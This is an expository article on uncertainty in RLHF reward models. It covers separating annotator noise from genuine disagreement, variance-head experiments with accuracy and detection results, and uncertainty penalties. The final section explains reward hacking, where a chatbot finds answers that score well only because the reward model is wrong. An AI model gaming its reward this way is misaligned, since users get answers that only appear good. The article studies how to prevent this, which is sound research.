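Suppose people choose answer A over answer B in 76 of 100 comparisons. It may be that 76% of people prefer A, or that everyone does but 24% of the clicks are mistakes. The votes and the best predicted probability are the same in both cases. Asking the same people again would help distinguish them, because people with stable tastes would repeat their choices, while random mistakes would make a person's two choices agree only about 64% of the time. This test isn't perfect, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's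 judgments shift systematically with their state during the work.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of real disagreements. They used individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. People clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common (38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, in the same order), and formatting and unclear prompts were also frequent. Errors in the answers, including factual mistakes, played a part in 14% and 24%.

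They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than annotator error. This is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators again, and a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a vote even if the annotator clicked carelessly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a variance head can identify divisive pairs. They trained one version with the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, and a second that also learned from ties and from whether each preference was slight or strong. The second version treats reward differences below 0.5 as ties and those above 1.5 as strong preferences, and these fixed thresholds give the variance a scale. "Detection" is 1 if the model perfectly separates divisive pairs from those people agree on, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

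| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Variance head, choices only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Variance head, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

The variance heads contained only a little information about real disagreement. With the choices-only loss, accuracy was also far below that of the single score, although Siththaranjan and Fang found no such drop on their data. On HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings detected disagreement better (0.65).

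Sun and colleagues simulated noisy labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data. They simulated ignorance by testing the model on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. Their uncertainty measure rose in both cases, so a high value could have either cause.

The measure is the average overlap between an answer's distribution and those of other answers, which can grow even if the variances stay the same. For example, two distributions with standard deviations of 1 have an overlap of 0.61 if their means are 2 apart and 0.88 if they are 1 apart. Swapping labels makes it harder to learn which answers are better, which pulls the means together. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the variance head detected the noise.

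In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of scale by using ordinary regression on numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They used the variance head to estimate noise in human preferences and an ensemble of three networks to estimate the model's ignorance. They then tested both on unfamiliar arithmetic questions, such as multiplication. The ensemble's disagreement rose, as intended, but so did the predicted variance. The variance head therefore also responded to unfamiliar questions, and Lou and colleagues suggested using its estimates to filter out such questions.

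The choice of loss also affected the predicted variance in their study. One version drew a random score from the predicted distribution and minimized its squared error. On average this error is (μ − y)² + σ², where y is the rating, so a variance of zero minimizes it whatever the ratings are. The predicted standard deviations shrank to about 0.01. Although its variance was meaningless, this version ranked answers best, scoring 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.0 for a network without a variance head and 91.7 for one trained with the Gaussian NLL.

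### Which uncertainty should a developer penalize?

A chatbot trained against a reward model may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong, a problem called *reward hacking*. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, could prevent this. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) therefore argues that a variance is useful in such a penalty only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed theirs to measure disagreement caused by hidden context instead, which would remain even with unlimited data.

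Penalties have still worked in practice. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a chatbot trained with the overlap penalty won up to 54.7% of comparisons against GPT-4o's answers, while one trained with a single-score model won 49.1%. Penalizing the standard deviation directly worked less well. Fang and colleagues also got better answers when they selected by a lower quantile. But both studies used another AI model to judge the results, which wouldn't show whether the penalty had removed answers that a minority of people needed.

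Newer work uses different evidence for each cause of uncertainty instead of relying on one variance for all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to measure disagreement and an ensemble to measure ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates how reliable annotators are while it learns the reward. The ensemble is worth the extra computation because *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that even identically configured reward models give inconsistent scores. With separate measures of disagreement and ignorance, a developer can penalize ignorance and decide separately how to handle answers people disagree about.
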